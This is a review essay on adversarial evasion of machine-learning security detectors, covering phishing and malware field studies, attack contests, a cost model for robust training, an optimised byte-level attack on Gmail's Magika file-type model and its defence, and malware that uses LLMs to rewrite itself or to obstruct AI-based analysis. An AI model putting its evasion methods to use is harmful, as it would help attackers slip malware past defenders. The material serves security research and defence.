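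In the 100 candidates, attackers used simple tricks, often more than one at a time. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23, cropped something in 20, and left out the name in 16. None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could be certain how a page was made only by asking the attacker. Their sample could also have missed optimised attacks, because it was drawn from pages the detector was uncertain about, and an attacker who pushes a page well past the detector's threshold gets a confident wrong answer. Someone looking at screenshots would also not easily notice a perturbation designed to be invisible. The study is good evidence that crude tricks work, but it doesn't show how rare the sophisticated ones are.

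### From phishing to malware

Small perturbations should suit phishing better than malware. The detector uses image classifiers, which small changes fool easily, and the page has to convince a victim who looks at it. If phishers blur and crop anyway, malware authors have even less reason to keep their changes small, because their files only have to deliver the payload, as Gilmer and colleagues observed.

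Malware authors, however, have better access to their target than phishers do. To learn the phishing detector's verdict, an attacker would have had to subscribe to the company's product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. Anyone can install a consumer antivirus product and test files against it in private. The phishing study therefore supports the general claim that attackers prefer low-effort methods, but its figures can't be used to estimate how often malware authors optimise against a detector.

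Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a 2020 malware contest. Some entrants submitted detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malware and flag at most 1% of harmless files. Others received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to alter them so that they evaded the detectors but still worked. These attackers could submit files and see the scores, which is all a black-box optimisation method needs. The winners still used a simple, well-known technique, and all 50 of their files evaded every detector. The best detector, which had a layer designed to catch people probing it with repeated queries, stopped 77% of all the malware submitted in the contest.

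A phishing contest the next year showed how hard it is to measure an attacker's effort. Four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven detectors. Researchers often measure effort by counting queries, and the winning team made the fewest, 320. But its two members finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with software that required little human work.

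### Cheaper ways past a detector

Criminals have several ways to evade detectors without optimisation. One is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's contents and adds a routine that restores them when the program runs. This hides most of the original code from a static detector. Another is rewriting the program so that it no longer matches any signature taken from earlier versions. Neither method requires a model of the detector, and the same packer can be used on many programs.

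Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) claim in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that off-the-shelf packing is an easier way to evade "all modern anti-virus systems" than machine learning. That is probably too strong, because a packed program still has to unpack itself and act, and a product that monitors behaviour can catch it then. But packing doesn't have to work every time, only often enough to be worth using.

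Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 Twitter discussion reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that most of the effort in an attack goes into building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common trace for defenders to recognise, rather than into optimising an adversarial example. He bet that if attackers used most of the published methods at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and force them to rewrite their tool, and that machine learning would not help the attackers.

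Battista Biggio, whose team attacked PDF detectors in 2013, replied that researchers had wanted to show that some kinds of model were much less secure than others, not to beat a complete antivirus product. He also agreed that norms were not much use for malware. Apruzzese and colleagues think Berlin and Biggio had different threats in mind, since Berlin worried about large-scale attacks and researchers often study subtle ones. The difference matters because an attacker who wants to get one file into one company doesn't need a tool that produces endless variety.

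Deployed products also combine several checks. Facebook's defence against spam, for example, has four layers. The first three look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity, and only the last examines the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and so has no clear signal to optimise against.

An attack that works very well against one component can be mediocre against the whole product. For example, a product might combine a static model with a separate check on behaviour. An optimised file gets past the static model 90% of the time, but its behaviour is unchanged, and the behavioural check misses only 20% of such malware. If the two checks err independently, 18% of attempts succeed. A rewritten program that gets past each check half the time succeeds in 25% of attempts.

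### When robustness is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues turn the economic argument into a formula for defenders. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a company gives up to make it robust, and $p$ the share of all inputs that are adversarial attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles any other input. If every error costs the same, the two models are equally good when

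$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z,$$

which simplifies to $z = pA$. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can afford to lose only 0.95 percentage points. It also costs more to train, by a factor that Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 in computing power. They conclude that most companies should not build one.

The result depends heavily on what a successful attack costs. If it costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

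$$z = \frac{kpA}{1 - p + kp}.$$

For $k = 10$, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points. But the loss couldn't all come from false alarms, because a malware detector that wrongly flagged an extra 8.7% of harmless files would be unusable.

Nobody knows $p$ for malware, and it isn't fixed, because attackers choose their methods partly based on the weaknesses defenders have left. Raff and colleagues accept this, and warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its model's accuracy, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in.

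The attacks in the literature require access that many attackers may not have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both access their model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. Without the requirement for access to the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. The researchers also compared the number of queries outsiders could make with the smallest number that published black-box attacks needed.

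| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on the range of query limits that is least common in practice. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents had such a system.

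Only 13.7% of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so the survey provides little evidence about malware detectors. Access also varies among security products. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* that systems that monitor a network for intrusions are internal, so outsiders can't normally query them. Outsiders can easily query antivirus products, because their makers sell them to the public.

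In one case study that Raff and colleagues discuss, researchers took apart a commercial antivirus product and found that content associated with trusted software could outweigh the signs of malice in a file. The product classified malware with such content added as benign. Raff and colleagues call robust learning one of the only viable remedies in this case. Elsewhere, they rate white-box evasion as impractical, arguing that someone who knows everything about a system probably has easier ways to harm it. That reasoning doesn't fit a product whose model is on the attacker's own computer.

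The attack exploited the learned model without keeping its changes small. It added content, a kind of change that monotonic classifiers resist.

### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that small, optimised changes can defeat a deployed product. The team, most of whom worked at Google, tested Gmail's malware scanning with the Gmail team's permission.

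Running every scanner on every attachment would take too much time and computing power, so Gmail first checks a file for known signatures, then identifies its type and sends it to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs. A neural network called Magika is one of the tools that identify the type. Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika instead of the scanners. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another file type, Gmail may send it to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

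Gmail's version of Magika had the same parameters as the one Google had published, so the team could compute gradients on an exact copy. They tested seven common file types and changed only bytes they could alter without breaking the format. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

They then tested the whole pipeline with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed. They changed the file further to get it past Gmail's other file-type checks and sent it to an account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. These changes could keep the file from opening normally on some computers. The team confirmed the malware still worked in the files used for this demonstration, but did not check every altered file in the study.

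#### Why so few bytes were enough

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. In a file of 3 million bytes, 13 bytes are about 0.0004% of the file but 0.8% of what Magika reads, so a change that is negligible relative to the whole file can be substantial for the model.

The attack also only had to make a PDF look like something else to one model. It didn't have to hide anything malicious or change the rest of the file. Gmail's specialised scanners depended on an earlier component to send them the right files, so a mistake there could keep a file from reaching a much stronger scanner. A chain of checks is usually harder to beat than a single check because the attacker has to get past them all, but a routing mistake could let the attacker skip one.

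The result from Nasr and colleagues shows that small changes can be enough, but not that the attacker had to keep them small. They counted altered bytes to measure how vulnerable the model was and to compare defences, and they note that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as valid an attack if it is still malicious.

#### The defence Gmail adopted

Nasr and colleagues adversarially trained versions of the model to resist changes of up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Each became more robust within its budget, but an attacker who exceeded the budget soon succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on unaltered files also fell, from 99% to 97% with a 10-byte budget and to below 90% with a 15-byte budget.

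Keeping a separately trained private copy helped only a little more. Attacks designed on one public model and limited to 10 bytes evaded the private copy 35% of the time. The success rate rose again when the attacker trained more substitute models and designed changes that evaded all of them.

The defence Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before passing them to the model. An attacker can still train substitute models, but without the key, the substitutes respond to different changes than the deployed model does. An attacker who used 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time against this defence. Only the key has to stay secret, which follows the rule from cryptography that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

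The protection covers only attacks designed on other models. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker could still succeed with full access to the deployed system or enough queries to it. Changing many bytes at random can also cause errors. The researchers aimed to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system, a more modest goal than making it robust.

The study doesn't show that any criminal has used such an attack, and the conditions were unusually favourable because the deployed model was free to download. But it does limit the argument that attackers have little reason to use gradients. That argument holds when packing is easier, but here gradients offered an alternative to the slow work of disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Nasr and colleagues suspect that many other security systems also rely on a component that wasn't designed to withstand attack.

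### Attacks that leave no record

A successful evasion produces no alert, so the attacks that work best are the least likely to appear in an incident database. Joyce and colleagues collected malware that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first, but the files don't show whether attackers had optimised the malware, packed it or written something new.

Analysts who have caught a file may still be unable to tell how its author chose the changes. Content selected with a gradient can look much like content copied from another program. A company's logs may show an attacker's queries to its online service, but they won't show tests run on a private copy of the product. Evidence from the attacker's side, such as captured software that computes adversarial examples, would be better.

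The lack of known cases still suggests that optimisation against learned detectors is not routine in mass-market crime, because security companies regularly take apart criminals' tools and somebody would probably have found and described the software by now. It is weaker evidence about espionage, where an attacker might use a tool against a handful of targets and never sell it.

### Malware rewritten with AI

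Companies that run AI models can see some of what attackers ask those models to do. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini model to vary its own code and avoid detection.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes another malware family that prompted Gemini for ways to disguise its code from signature-based detection. Two others, which Google links to suspected Russian operations against Ukrainian organisations, contained large amounts of AI-written decoy code. One of them checked 32 times whether the computer was set to daylight saving time, apparently to look like an ordinary administrative program. The other included AI-written comments identifying certain blocks of code as unused.

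These additions are an old kind of disguise that AI has made easier to produce. They were not small, and nothing in the descriptions indicates that attackers chose them by testing them against a detector. Google's analysts call much of this activity experimental, and in February Google Threat Intelligence Group described the benefit to attackers as a gain in productivity.

Malware can get past signatures just by being new. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (July 2026) reported that the security company Huntress had found an AI-written script in a real intrusion. Because the script was unique, no existing signature would have matched it, and the attacker did not need to optimise anything. The case supports monitoring behaviour, because the script still had to do the same things as earlier tools of its kind.

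AI assistance doesn't guarantee that malware will succeed. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12, or 3%, had reached computers in real use. The count includes only malware that the company found and could link to AI, so it would miss the most successful samples. Some AI-linked malware isn't criminal. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts that the university's researchers built ransomware as a demonstration, which the security firm ESET at first mistook for an active threat.

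Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports for the security company Cisco Talos that malware authors are developing ways to obstruct or defeat automated analysis by AI. A learned component can therefore be a deliberate target even if attackers don't compute gradients.

The report closest to describing optimisation is a Russian security news article, *Касперский нашёл вредонос?* ("Kaspersky found the malware?") (Antipov, 2026). It describes an automatic cycle in which AI rewrites malware after an antivirus product catches it, then tries again. This single news report needs confirmation, but the method is plausible and requires little knowledge of the detector. The cycle is a crude black-box search in which each verdict determines whether the attacker needs another version. Unlike Lowd and Meek's spammer, an attacker whose AI model can rewrite a whole program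 has no reason to stay close to the original.
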